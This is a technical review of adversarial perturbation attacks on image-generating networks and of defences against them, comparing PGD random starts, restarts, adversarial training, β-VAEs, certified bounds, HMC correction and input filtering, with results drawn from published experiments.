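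Protection may also become more useful to artists over time, as they post new work. Over 40% of those with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total each year, and most said their style had changed over their career. Protection won't become more useful in this way to someone whose face is already in dozens of old photographs online, because the model user can train on those and ignore the protected ones.

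## What experiments show about random starts and restarts

If an attack's loss has a usable gradient at the clean picture, the attack can start anywhere within the budget, and only experiments can show whether a random start does more damage. Researchers have rarely tested this on generative models. The best evidence comes from Ruiz and colleagues, who compared I-FGSM and PGD on image-translation networks. Both attacks took 20 steps of 0.01 and pushed the output away from G(x). The only difference Ruiz and colleagues describe is that PGD started at a random point within the budget.

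| Network | ε | Disrupted, I-FGSM / PGD | Mean error, I-FGSM | Mean error, PGD | Effect of the random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.05 | 100% / 100% | 1.525 | 1.479 | −3% |
| GANimation | 0.05 | 34.9% / 30.4% | 0.046 | 0.044 | −4% |
| GANimation | 0.1 | 93.9% / 83.7% | 0.098 | 0.077 | −21% |
| pix2pixHD | 0.05 | 100% / 100% | 1.110 | 1.084 | −2% |
| CycleGAN, horses | 0.05 | 100% / 100% | 0.242 | 0.253 | +5% |
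| CycleGAN, Monet | 0.05 | 100% / 100% | 0.802 | 0.898 | +12% |

The random start slightly weakened the attack on StarGAN and pix2pixHD, weakened it more on GANimation at the larger budget, and strengthened it on both CycleGANs.

Both attacks had enough steps to cross the allowed region. Twenty steps can move a value by 0.2, which is twice the width of the region at ε = 0.05 and exactly its width at ε = 0.1. But a value usually takes some steps in the wrong direction, which may explain the large gap on GANimation at ε = 0.1. If the gradient has the right sign in 15 of the 20 steps, the value makes net progress of 0.1. At ε = 0.05, that is enough to reach its best limit from any start. At ε = 0.1, it is enough from the clean picture, but half of all uniform starts are too far away. Running both attacks for 40 steps would test this explanation.

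It would not explain why the random start helped on CycleGAN. A wide start may reach maxima there that an attack starting near the clean photograph cannot, and the 12% gain on the Monet network is the clearest hint of this in the comparison.

### How much of the difference is chance

Ruiz and colleagues report averages over pictures, but not the spread between starts or the number of starts per picture. The success rates on GANimation come from 4,000 outputs, made by applying 80 facial movements to each of 50 photographs, so one unusually resistant photograph could affect 80 results.

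A second experiment on StarGAN gives some idea of the uncertainty. With the same loss, the mean error was 1.574 for I-FGSM and 1.480 for PGD. The I-FGSM error was 0.049 higher than in the first experiment, where the two attacks differed by 0.046. I-FGSM should give the same result every time if the photographs and settings are the same. Different photographs could explain the change, but PGD's average hardly changed.

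I-FGSM did 4 to 10% more damage than PGD with all five references tried in the second experiment: a black picture, a white picture, random noise, the input and the clean output. This makes it more believable that the random start is slightly worse on StarGAN, although the five comparisons probably used the same photographs. With only 10 steps, the errors were 1.011 for I-FGSM and 0.981 for PGD. On five versions of StarGAN with defences, the two attacks never differed by more than 0.005.

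The number of steps seems to matter much more than the random start. On GANimation at ε = 0.05, the random start lowered the share of disrupted outputs by 4.5 percentage points, while an 80-step attack disrupted more than twice as many outputs as 20-step PGD.

### How I-FGSM left the clean picture

Ruiz and colleagues report that FGSM and I-FGSM both disrupted every StarGAN output, although neither method should be able to move away from the exact clean image when G(x) is the reference.

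The paper does not mention a small random offset for either attack, and neither does the README that Ruiz and colleagues published with their code. The README lists the number of steps, the budget and the step size as the settings to change in the attack.py script in each network's folder. Its test command for CycleGAN turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. If the published experiments used the same setting, dropout can't have moved the CycleGAN attack off the clean picture.

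Rounding differences are another possible cause. The documentation of Torchattacks, Kim's attack library, includes a general warning that some operations on graphics processors do not give exactly the same result each time. This is not evidence about what happened in these experiments, so the cause is still unknown.

The amount of damage cannot show whether an attack started from a small offset or from a rounding error. A small offset δ gives a first gradient of about 2JᵀJδ, where J is the Jacobian of G at x, and a rounding gap e between two computations of G(x) gives 2Jᵀe. Multiplying by Jᵀ favours pixel changes to which the network is sensitive, so either cause could make the first sign step effective. Recording the perturbation just before the first gradient is computed would show whether the attack had an offset.

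The meaning of the table's comparison depends on how I-FGSM started. If it started with tiny noise, the table compares a small random start with a full-sized one, and the full-sized start did better only on CycleGAN. If it started at the clean image and relied on rounding, its first direction depended partly on the hardware. The runs that pushed the output away from the input did not have this problem. On StarGAN, I-FGSM was 6 to 7% ahead of PGD whether the reference was the input or G(x), so the way it started in the G(x) runs does not seem to have put it at a disadvantage.

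Segalis and Galili used the attack as a baseline against face-swapping models. They describe it only as PGD with a random starting point drawn from the whole perturbation budget.

### Different starts, different perturbations

Kuzina and colleagues made six untargeted perturbations per picture because different starts gave different results. They averaged the six results, whereas an attacker using restarts would keep the best one. For targeted attacks, they made only one perturbation for each pair of original and target.

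Some of this variety follows from the mathematics. The attack maximises ‖Jδ‖², and if the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited and one eigenvalue of JᵀJ is larger than the rest, there are two best perturbations, v and −v. A random start is equally likely to lead to either, so six starts all lead to the same one for only one picture in 32 on average. The two perturbations move the latent code equally far in opposite directions, and the decoder may turn the resulting codes into quite different pictures.

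More than two distinct results would need another explanation, such as nearly equal eigenvalues or runs that stopped too early. With nearly equal eigenvalues, all six losses would be close to the maximum, whereas some would fall clearly short if runs had stopped too early. Kuzina and colleagues do not report the losses of individual runs.

Chu and colleagues used random starts to make LaMa, a network that repairs photographs, fill the same hole in several ways. Each run has a tiny random start and takes ten sign steps, each 5% smaller than the last. The pictures differed from one another by an average LPIPS of 0.061 and were slightly less realistic than LaMa's usual output, with an FID of 53.0 compared with 50.4.

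The noise alone does not produce the variety, since Chu and colleagues found that random changes to the input had little effect on the output. It chooses the direction of the first step. Their loss sums absolute differences, so its gradient close to the clean picture is approximately

Jᵀ sign(Jδ).

As with the squared distance, the signs depend on the direction of the noise, not its size. Noise in another direction can change many of them, so later steps start from different pictures.

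To measure this sensitivity, Chu and colleagues ran the attack on the same masked photographs from five starts with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁷, which is close to the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0.5 to 1 (about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷). The average distance between the updated perturbations was 3.9 × 10⁻³ with sign steps and 2.54 × 10⁻⁵ with Adam. Chu and colleagues attribute the greater diversity of their results to this sensitivity.

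The comparison with Adam is less convincing than the factor of about 150 suggests. Chu and colleagues don't give Adam's learning rate. Adam's first step is nearly the sign of the gradient multiplied by that rate, so a low rate alone would shrink the distances. The text describes distances between pairs of runs, but the formula printed with the results measures the change from one step to the next. The test also compares perturbations, which may differ without changing the filled-in picture much. Some of the variety in the finished pictures may also come from the step size, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 in the hole-filling experiments.

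Even if the random start accounts for most of the variety, this is only weak evidence that restarts help a saboteur or an owner. Several fillings of a hole can be equally far from the default, and an attacker who wants maximum damage gains nothing from finding more than one.

### Starts, timesteps and sampling seeds in diffusion models

Comparisons of starting points or restarts are hard to find for attacks on diffusion models, and researchers usually vary other settings. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) tests 10, 20 and 40 attack steps with five prompts and two versions of Stable Diffusion. For one prompt on version 1.4, going from 10 steps to 40 lowered SSIM from 0.477 to 0.444 and raised FID from 120 to 139, so the attack became somewhat stronger. The ablation does not compare the 40-step run with four 10-step runs from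 different starts, which would have taken the same number of gradients.

These attacks also have sources of chance other than the random start. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a 150-step PGD attack on a denoising loss, with timesteps drawn at random from 1 to 100. Two runs with the same starting perturbation can therefore end with different ones. To isolate the effect of the start, a researcher has to use the same sequence of timesteps and noise samples in both runs, or repeat each run many times and average the results.

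The model user's sampling seed adds more randomness after the attack has finished. It sets the noise from which the model generates or edits a picture and is unrelated to PGD's starting point, though papers may describe both as starting from random noise. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022), which concerns the model's noise, uses a diffusion model to clean attacked pictures before a classifier labels them. The classifier was right 91.9% of the time when the diffusion model began from pure noise, guided by the attacked picture, and 83.7% when it began from the attacked picture itself. In another test, removing the fresh noise that the model adds while sampling cut accuracy from 91.4% to 10.0%. Randomness in the generator can evidently matter a great deal, but these experiments provide no evidence about the effect of the attack's random starting point.

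### What restarts did for attacks on classifiers

Some experiments have compared random and clean starts directly on classifiers, and in at least one of them the start made very little difference. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), an adversarially trained classifier had 43.20% accuracy under a 7-step attack with a random start and 43.27% when the attack started from the clean picture. The paper concludes that PGD benefits from the random start, but the difference would be seven pictures in a test set of 10,000.

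Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD.

| Attack | Gradients per picture, at most | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 45.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 200 | 45.21% |
| WITCHcraft, 100 steps | 100 | 45.20% |

Ten short runs used up to twice as many gradients as one long run and lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points more. Lengthening a single run was more efficient, as it was in Mądry and colleagues' own tests on digits. WITCHcraft keeps the random start and also multiplies each pixel's step by a random factor between 0 and 2. It matched the restarts with half the gradients. Random timesteps might help attacks on diffusion models explore in a similar way, which would make restarts even less useful, but this is a guess.

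Restarts also take less computation against a classifier than against a generative model. The attacker can stop as soon as the label changes and restart only on the pictures whose label has not changed. Damage to a generated picture has no such end point, so an attacker who wants the most damage has to run every restart in full.

Results from restarts depend on whether a paper reports the average run or the best one. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two image classifier designs, first with attack success rates averaged over several runs and then with three random starts per image. Success rates were higher with three starts, as expected if one success in three counts, but the ranking of the two designs stayed the same.

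The gain from restarts depends on how much success varies between starts. PGD disrupted 30.4% of GANimation's outputs at the smaller budget. Three starts would still disrupt 30.4% if the attack fails on the same outputs from every start, but about 66% if each start has an independent 30.4% chance on every output. The published average doesn't include the spread between starts, so it is compatible with either figure.

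### Designing a fair test

A fair test would give every attack the same number of gradients per picture. With 400 gradients, a researcher could compare one run of 400 steps, four runs of 100 and ten runs of 40. The test would start each version from tiny noise and from noise across the whole budget, and also from the clean picture if the loss has a gradient there. With ε = 8 levels, a 40-step run needs steps of at least 0.4 levels to cross the region, and larger steps would allow for some wrong signs. The best step size probably depends on the length of the run, so a fair test would tune it separately for each version, on pictures outside the test.

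Tests of restarts on diffusion models should also include a version of the attack that spends the extra gradients on averaging over more timesteps and noises, which may be a better use of them than restarts. If the attack backpropagates through the edit itself, the tests should count backward passes through the denoiser, because a single gradient may take 10 or more of them.

Each version of the attack should run several times on every picture, each time from a new random start. The mean result predicts what an owner gets from running the attack once, and the spread between starts on the same picture indicates how much choosing the best run could help. All the runs it is chosen from must fit within the gradient budget together, since ten runs of a 400-gradient attack use 4,000 gradients. Versions should be compared on the same picture, and 80 edits of one face should not count as 80 independent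 tests.

The owner must also choose the best perturbation before the model user generates anything, so the researcher should choose it with one set of generation seeds and measure the damage with new seeds that neither the attack nor the selection has used. If ten perturbations are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance in a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Measuring with new seeds removes this bias. The researcher should compare the results with edits of the clean picture made with the same new seeds. StarGAN has no sampling seed, but a test on it can hold back some of the edits, such as a hair colour that the attack never used.

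## Defences built into the model

A user who expects perturbed images can train the model to withstand them or change how it computes the latent code. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on small autoencoders, and much less on GANs and diffusion models.

### Adversarial training without a label

Mądry and colleagues trained their robust classifiers by solving

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

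where θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. The inner maximisation is a PGD attack on the current model, and the outer step updates the weights on the perturbed picture. The label stays fixed throughout, because a faintly perturbed picture of a cat still shows a cat.

A generator has no label to compare its output with, so adversarial training needs another reference. An autoencoder can use the clean picture, since it should reconstruct x from x + δ. Networks such as pix2pixHD train on matched pairs, so they can use the true partner of each picture. StarGAN has no such target, because its training data contain no photograph of the same person in the same pose with different hair. The generator's own clean output G(x, c) could serve as the reference, but it changes with every update, and a generator that returned the same grey picture for every input would match it perfectly.

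Ruiz and colleagues let the discriminator D judge the output instead. In ordinary training, D tries to raise the loss E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x, c)))] and G tries to lower it, where E is an average over the training data. They tested two modified versions:

- Generator training: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + δ, c)))]
- Generator and discriminator training: E[log D(x + δ₁)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + δ₂, c) + δ₃))]

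The first version trains the generator to produce a realistic picture even when its input is perturbed. The second also perturbs the real and generated pictures given to the discriminator. Neither loss compares the output for x + δ with the output for x, so a realistic picture of a slightly different face would satisfy both, unless other parts of StarGAN's training prevent it.

StarGAN networks were trained for 50,000 iterations against 10-step PGD with ε = 0.1. They were then attacked with ε = 0.05, in 10 steps of 0.01, by an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

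| Training | Disrupted by FGSM | Disrupted by PGD | Mean error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0.981 |
| Generator | 15.6% | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| Generator and discriminator | 17.2% | 87.6% | 0.136 |

The defence barely reduces the share of outputs that PGD disrupts. Training both networks did cut the mean error by 86%, but the remaining error is still well above the threshold of 0.05. Adding blur lowered the share of disrupted outputs to 37.2%.

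Ruiz and colleagues give no image-quality figures for the retrained generators. This is a serious gap because the error is measured against the same generator's output for the clean picture, so a generator that had learned to make only slight edits would score well while being less useful. The training also takes a lot of computation, since each 10-step attack adds ten gradient computations to an update, and the second version needs up to three attacks.

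### A heavier penalty on the latent code

The best-known change to an autoencoder's training is the β-VAE, which maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)].

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for the picture x, p(x | z) is the probability the decoder gives to x when decoding z, and p(z) is the standard normal distribution. Setting β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE. A larger β pulls the codes of all pictures towards the same distribution, which leaves fewer regions of the code space where the decoder was not trained to produce a sensible picture.

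Khan and Storkey trained 50 models on handwritten digits and 50 on pictures of clothes, with β between 0.01 and 10. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue of the encoder's JᵀJ fell, and spoiling the reconstruction required a longer step along the most sensitive directions. The attack was again a single step, but it accounted for the defence by using each defended model's own Jacobian.

In the 2021 paper by Kuzina and colleagues, a larger β made optimised attacks move the latent code less, as measured by the symmetric KL divergence, but the reconstructions still followed the target.

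The two findings are compatible. Between β = 1 and β = 10, the average divergence of the codes from the standard normal fell from 15.1 to 3.9, so the codes of different pictures probably overlapped much more. The target's code was then closer, and a short move was enough to reach it. The decoder had to turn smaller differences between codes into the same differences between pictures. A small movement in latent space is therefore poor evidence of robustness when comparing models trained with different values of β.

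The same problem affects the eigenvalue test. If an encoder made every code ten times smaller and the decoder made up for it, the eigenvalues of the encoder's JᵀJ would fall a hundredfold without changing any reconstruction. The version from Khan and Storkey that includes the decoder avoids this.

A large β greatly reduces image quality. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) reported in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* that the squared error of reconstructed MNIST digits was 579 at β = 1, 824 at β = 2 and 2,499 at β = 10. They tried β at 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust model. Under attacks with a budget of 0.2, this model raised the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.50 on MNIST but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.41 on Fashion-MNIST. The reconstruction errors listed for the chosen models match β = 2, so raising β to 5 or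 10 apparently gave no further protection.

### Smoother encoders

β penalises everything the code says about the picture. Willetts and colleagues proposed penalising only the total correlation,

KL[q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · …],

which measures how far the numbers in the code are from being independent across the whole dataset. They combined this penalty with a hierarchy of latent codes, and Khan and Storkey credit the combination with sharp reconstructions as well as robustness. The two parts seem to need each other. According to Kuzina and colleagues, Willetts and colleagues themselves found that up to five levels of codes gave no robustness without the penalty. The 2022 tests found no consistent gain from the penalty in a VAE with one level.

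Cemgil and colleagues' Smooth Encoder method uses PGD during training. For each picture, it searches within an ℓ∞ budget for the perturbation that moves the code distribution furthest, measured by the Wasserstein distance, and then trains the encoder to reduce that distance. The encoder's own code for the clean picture replaces the label, so this inner attack cannot start at the clean picture. A related method, the autoencoding VAE, is meant to make the model encode its own reconstructions consistently.

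Kuzina and colleagues quote results for these methods on coloured handwritten digits. The attack changes the image so that a simple classifier, given only the latent code, predicts the wrong digit. The two Smooth Encoders appear to differ in their training budget.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.2 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 100% | 4% | 2% | 261 |
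| Smooth Encoder, 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 2% | 1,372 |
| Smooth Encoder, 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 87% | 1,375 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97% | 88% | 55% | 1,372 |

If the labels give the training budget, the protection disappeared at twice that budget. The attack targeted the defended encoder directly, so the test was fair in that respect. The loss of image quality is harder to judge. The reconstruction errors are about five times the ordinary VAE's, but Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the original papers, and the models and test procedures may also differ.

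Khan and Storkey offer mixup as a way to smooth the latent space without the blur of a large β. It blends two training pictures and their codes in the same proportion,

xₘ = αxᵢ + (1 − α)xⱼ and zₘ = αzᵢ + (1 − α)zⱼ,

and adds this penalty to the VAE's loss:

‖zₘ − E(xₘ)‖ + ‖D(zₘ) − xₘ‖,

where E is now the encoder and D the decoder. The encoder has to place the blended picture between the two originals, and the decoder has to turn a code in between into the blend. They draw α from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most blends look mainly like one of the two pictures.

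Mixup lowered the largest eigenvalue on both digits and clothes. Khan and Storkey also moved images along the five most sensitive directions of the trained encoder, but they didn't run PGD. They show example reconstructions as evidence of quality and acknowledge that mixup may leave regions of latent space empty. Training the decoder to produce blends also makes its behaviour between real codes predictable but not realistic.

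### More data and larger layers

An encoder can also be unsmooth simply because it has overfitted. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, point out that the encoder receives the same pictures in every pass through the training data, whereas the decoder receives freshly drawn codes. They measure the consequence for attacks with a robustness gap,

MS-SSIM(x, x + δ) − MS-SSIM(x̃, x̃′),

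where x̃ and x̃′ are the reconstructions of the clean and perturbed pictures. The gap is large if two inputs look alike but their reconstructions don't. For the 2021 attack on the top level of NVAE, it would be 0.74.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the VAE's training pictures with samples from a diffusion model trained on the same pictures. A diffusion model can supply as many different samples as the training needs, including samples that fall between the original pictures, which rotating or rescaling one picture at a time cannot produce. They report that VAEs trained this way were more robust, and the improvement didn't require an unlimited supply of samples.

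Enlarging the layers next to the latent code, which also lengthens the code, helped too, but enlarging other layers hurt the model's performance. The benefit is a little surprising, because JᵀJ can have more nonzero eigenvalues when the code is longer, which gives the attacker more directions to exploit. The reduction in overfitting may outweigh this. Both findings concern VAEs that had overfitted, so they may not apply to an encoder trained on a very large image dataset. The attack maximised the symmetric KL divergence between codes, so a smaller gap is mainly evidence of robustness to that attack.

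### Certified bounds on the reconstruction

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of damage. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) obtains a certificate by limiting how fast each network's output can change with its input. A network has Lipschitz constant M if its outputs for any two inputs are never more than M times as far apart as the inputs. The largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is then at most M² for every possible picture.

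If the decoder has constant a and the encoder's mean has constant b, and the model uses the mean as its code, a perturbation can move the reconstruction by at most ab‖δ‖₂. With randomly drawn codes, two reconstructions of the same picture already differ, so Barrett and colleagues certify a probability: with probability at least P, the reconstructions of x and x + δ differ by no more than r. If the encoder's standard deviations σ are fixed in advance, this holds for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

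R = √((1 − P)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

All the quantities on the right-hand side are known before training, so the model's builder can choose the guarantee then. A second formula sometimes gives a larger R, and the certificate uses the larger of the two values.

Barrett and colleagues enforce the constants by repeatedly adjusting each layer's weight matrix until it no longer stretches any direction. They also replace the usual activation function with one that sorts values in small groups, which can't increase distances either. They then scale each of the L layers by the L-th root of M, so that the whole network has constant M.

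This can guarantee very little. The experiments on handwritten digits used r = 8 and P = 0.5, and one test had ‖σ‖ = 0.1. With those values, the formula gives R = 0.22 for a = b = 5 and R = 0.05 for a = b = 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.22 can change all 784 pixels by about 2/255 each, whereas a budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a length of 0.88. The guarantee also permits large damage, since a distance of 8 is a root-mean-square change of 0.29 per pixel, and it holds only with a probability of one half.

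Attacks suggest that these models are more robust than the certificate can prove. Barrett and colleagues searched for the ℓ2 perturbation that moved the reconstruction furthest and estimated the minimum length needed to break the guarantee. The estimate always exceeded the certified R, often by a wide margin, and on average it was also larger than for an ordinary VAE. Constants below about 5 damaged reconstructions too much, and with constants above about 10 the models were no more robust than ordinary ones. The experiments used fully connected networks with three layers and codes of 10 numbers.

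The certificate covers every attack within R, including attacks not yet invented, regardless of what the attacker knows. It does not cover perturbations larger than R, changes to the network, or damage that ℓ2 distance measures badly. For example, a reconstruction could stay within the ℓ2 limit and still lose a small feature that matters to the user.

### Correcting the code after encoding

The 2022 method from Kuzina and colleagues defends a trained VAE without changing it. An encoder only approximates the posterior p(z | x), the distribution of codes that could plausibly have produced the picture x. They hypothesize that an attack exploits errors in this approximation and sends the picture to a code that, according to the decoder, is unlikely to have produced it. The model's user can then use the decoder to search for a better code.

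They do this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling. It treats the code z as the position of a ball rolling over a surface whose height is

U(z) = −log p(x + δ | z) − log p(z).

The surface is low where the code fits both the received picture and the standard normal distribution. The procedure is:

1. Encode the perturbed picture to get a starting code z.
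2. Draw a random momentum and follow the ball's motion for a number of small steps, using the gradient of U.
3. Keep the new code with probability min(1, e^(H_old − H_new)), where H is the height plus the kinetic energy; otherwise return to the old code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then decode the final code.

The user has only the perturbed picture, so the chain moves towards the posterior for x + δ rather than x. This still helps because the two posteriors are close when δ is small. Kuzina and colleagues bound the distance between the corrected codes and the encoder's codes for the clean picture by a sum of three terms. The first shrinks as the chain runs longer, the second is the encoder's ordinary approximation error on the clean picture, and the third goes to zero as the perturbation does. The result describes the limit of very small perturbations, so it is not a certificate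 of robustness for any particular perturbation budget.

In the main tests, the attacker knew the encoder but did not know about the correction. PGD attacked each of 50 pictures from ten random starts, taking 50 steps from each start to maximise the symmetric KL divergence. The starting noise was much wider than the budget, so clipping it to the budget would put most pixel values at one of their limits. The table gives the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions, where 1 means identical.

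| Dataset | ε | Ordinary VAE | β-VAE | Total-correlation penalty | Ordinary VAE with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

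HMC gives the best result in every row, though the improvement on Fashion-MNIST is small. (The paper's main table lists higher β-VAE scores for coloured digits, but they are the same as its MNIST scores, so the appendix figures used here are probably the right ones.)

The abstract's claim that performance on unattacked inputs doesn't fall holds for reconstructions but not for classifiers that use the latent code. Reconstruction error on clean MNIST digits dropped from 579 to 478, but classification accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90% to 76% on MNIST, from 78% to 56% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 100% to 42% for the digits in coloured MNIST. Accuracy may have fallen because the classifier learned from the encoder's mean codes and then had to label codes that HMC had moved.

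HMC is also slow. A digit took 0.05 seconds with 500 rounds of HMC, compared with 0.0001 seconds without it. A face took 63 seconds with the 1,000 rounds used for NVAE, compared with 0.43 seconds without HMC. Shorter chains might be enough, since most of the benefit in a test on digits came within the first 100 rounds.

Kuzina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the correction and maximises the distance between the corrected codes. The attack failed at small budgets, and at large ones it changed the visible digit, for example from a four to a zero, so the reconstruction was correct for the altered picture. This is encouraging, but each gradient used a new random chain, which they suggest made a good perturbation harder to find. Averaging the gradient over several chains might help the attacker considerably, as with random timesteps in AdvDM. Kuzina and colleagues leave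 stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

### Robust encoders and denoisers in diffusion models

A latent diffusion model offers a simple answer to the missing label, because its original encoder can provide one. The model user keeps a frozen copy E₀, trains a new encoder E, and solves

minimise over E the average of max ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The new encoder must map a perturbed image to the same code that the old encoder gave the clean image. The denoiser and decoder can then stay unchanged, as in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, because they still receive the kind of codes they were trained on.

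Training the denoiser takes more care. Suppose the encoder turns the perturbed picture into z′ instead of the clean code z, and the noisy code is aₜz′ + bₜn. In ordinary training the denoiser predicts n, which leads back to z′ with the damage intact. To lead back to the clean code, it must instead predict

n + (aₜ/bₜ)(z′ − z).

The denoiser has to make a big correction at timesteps with little noise, where aₜ/bₜ is large, but the correction is small compared with n when there is a lot of noise. Fine-tuning on perturbed pictures with the usual loss would therefore teach the model to reproduce the perturbations.

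A low-rank defence reduces the computation needed for such training in the same way as LoRA. It replaces each weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B, which has few columns, and A, which has few rows. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and a correction of rank 8, the user trains 16,384 numbers instead of more than a million. If the user can tell which pictures are clean, they can also switch the correction off for those pictures to avoid losing quality. An attacker who has the corrected weights can run PGD on W + BA just as easily as on W, so the low rank reduces computation but does not itself add robustness.

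Lipschitz certificates would be difficult to extend to these models because the constants of successive steps multiply. If each denoising step stretched distances by at most 10%, fifty steps could stretch them by a factor of up to about 117, not counting the encoder and decoder.

### What surviving PGD leaves open

A successful PGD attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor. The result depends heavily on the attack used. When StarGAN's generator and discriminator had both been through adversarial training, PGD still disrupted about five times as many outputs as FGSM. That PGD attack had only ten steps, just enough to cross the allowed range if none went in the wrong direction, so a longer attack might have disrupted more.

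How strong a defence appears also depends on the attack's loss. Kuzina and colleagues compared several ways of measuring the distance between codes and found that none was consistently the most damaging. Surviving an attack that uses one of them is therefore weak evidence that a defence would survive the others, or an attack on the finished picture. They also averaged the results of the ten attacks on each picture instead of keeping the most damaging one. Barrett and colleagues warn that several defences for classifiers looked strong until somebody designed a better attack.

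A careful test would differentiate through the whole defence, average out its randomness, try losses on both the latent code and the output, and keep the worst result over several starts. It should also raise the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds. If even a huge budget does no damage, the attack is probably broken. A certified radius R is a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that breaks the model, and the smallest successful perturbation found by an attack gives an upper bound.

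How much the attacker should know in a test of a defence depends on who the attacker is. Because a saboteur can study the defended model and adapt, only a test with full knowledge is convincing. The owner of a picture can't change copies that others have already saved, so a defence can succeed against those copies even if PGD with full knowledge of the defence would easily defeat it.

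## Defences that clean the input image

A model user can also process each picture before the model receives it, without changing the model. In this section, the attacker is nearly always an owner protecting a picture. PGD tunes every pixel value to one exact input, so any change to the picture before it reaches the model can spoil the tuning.

### What filters do to a perturbation

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it, and σ sets the width of the average in pixels. Averaging is linear, so blurring x + δ gives the blurred picture plus the blurred perturbation. If δ consists of regular stripes, a blur with σ = 1.5 leaves about 84% of their strength when they repeat every 16 pixels, but only about 6% when they repeat every 4. The photograph loses less contrast than fine stripes do because most of its contrast lies in broad shapes.

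Protective perturbations contain a lot of fine detail. In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) measured the power of images at each spatial frequency, from broad shapes down to single pixels. Images protected with PhotoGuard, AdvDM and similar methods had more power at high frequencies than natural photographs do. A full-sized random start can add to this, since independent random values have equal power at all frequencies. Blurring with σ = 1.5 reduces the standard deviation of such noise to about 19% of its original value, which for a uniform start with a budget of 8 levels means from 4.6 levels to 0.9.

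JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for finer ones. Suppose a fine pattern has strength 0 in the clean picture and the rounding step is 20. Rounding removes a perturbation that adds 9 to the strength but increases one that adds 11 to 20, so compression can also enlarge a perturbation. Resizing mixes neighbouring values, much as blur does, and shifts the perturbation relative to the grid on which the network processes the picture.

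Adding random noise to an image doesn't remove a perturbation, so it is useful mainly before a denoiser, which tends to remove both.

### When the attacker knows about the blur

Ruiz and colleagues tested a Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 on StarGAN, against an attacker who knew about the blur and backpropagated through it. FGSM disrupted only 37.6% of the outputs, but PGD still disrupted 89.2%. The blur reduced the mean error under PGD from 0.981 to 0.133. Adversarial training of the generator and discriminator gave almost the same error, 0.136, but required much more computation.

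PGD disrupted 37.2% of the outputs when blur was combined with that training. The mean error was 0.062, above the threshold of 0.05, even though most outputs fell below that threshold. The disrupted outputs must therefore have had an average error of at least 0.08.

PGD still works against a known blur because the gradient is computed through the blur. This smooths the gradient, so the attack concentrates the perturbation in broad patterns that survive blurring. There are fewer of these patterns, which would explain why the attack does less damage.

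An attacker who doesn't know about the blur has no reason to avoid fine patterns, so the blur removes much of the perturbation. In this grey-box setting, Ruiz and colleagues found that even a weak blur could make the perturbation useless while preserving the quality of StarGAN's edit. The model user loses this advantage if the attacker guesses the filter.

### Preparing for many filters at once

The attacker can prepare for several possible filters. Expectation over transformation, a method from Athalye and colleagues, maximises the average

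E[L(G(T(x + δ)), r)],

where T is a random transformation such as a rotation, a blur or added noise. With K blurs on the attacker's list, each step computes K gradients and follows their average. A pattern that only works without blur contributes little to that average, while one that survives most of the blurs contributes every time.

Ruiz and colleagues propose a version that needs less computation, which they call a spread-spectrum attack. It uses one blur per step and cycles through the list, as their attack on GANimation cycled through facial movements. (The printed formula blurs the network's output, but the text describes blurring its input.) With ten blurs, an 80-step attack computes 80 gradients, compared with 800 for the full average.

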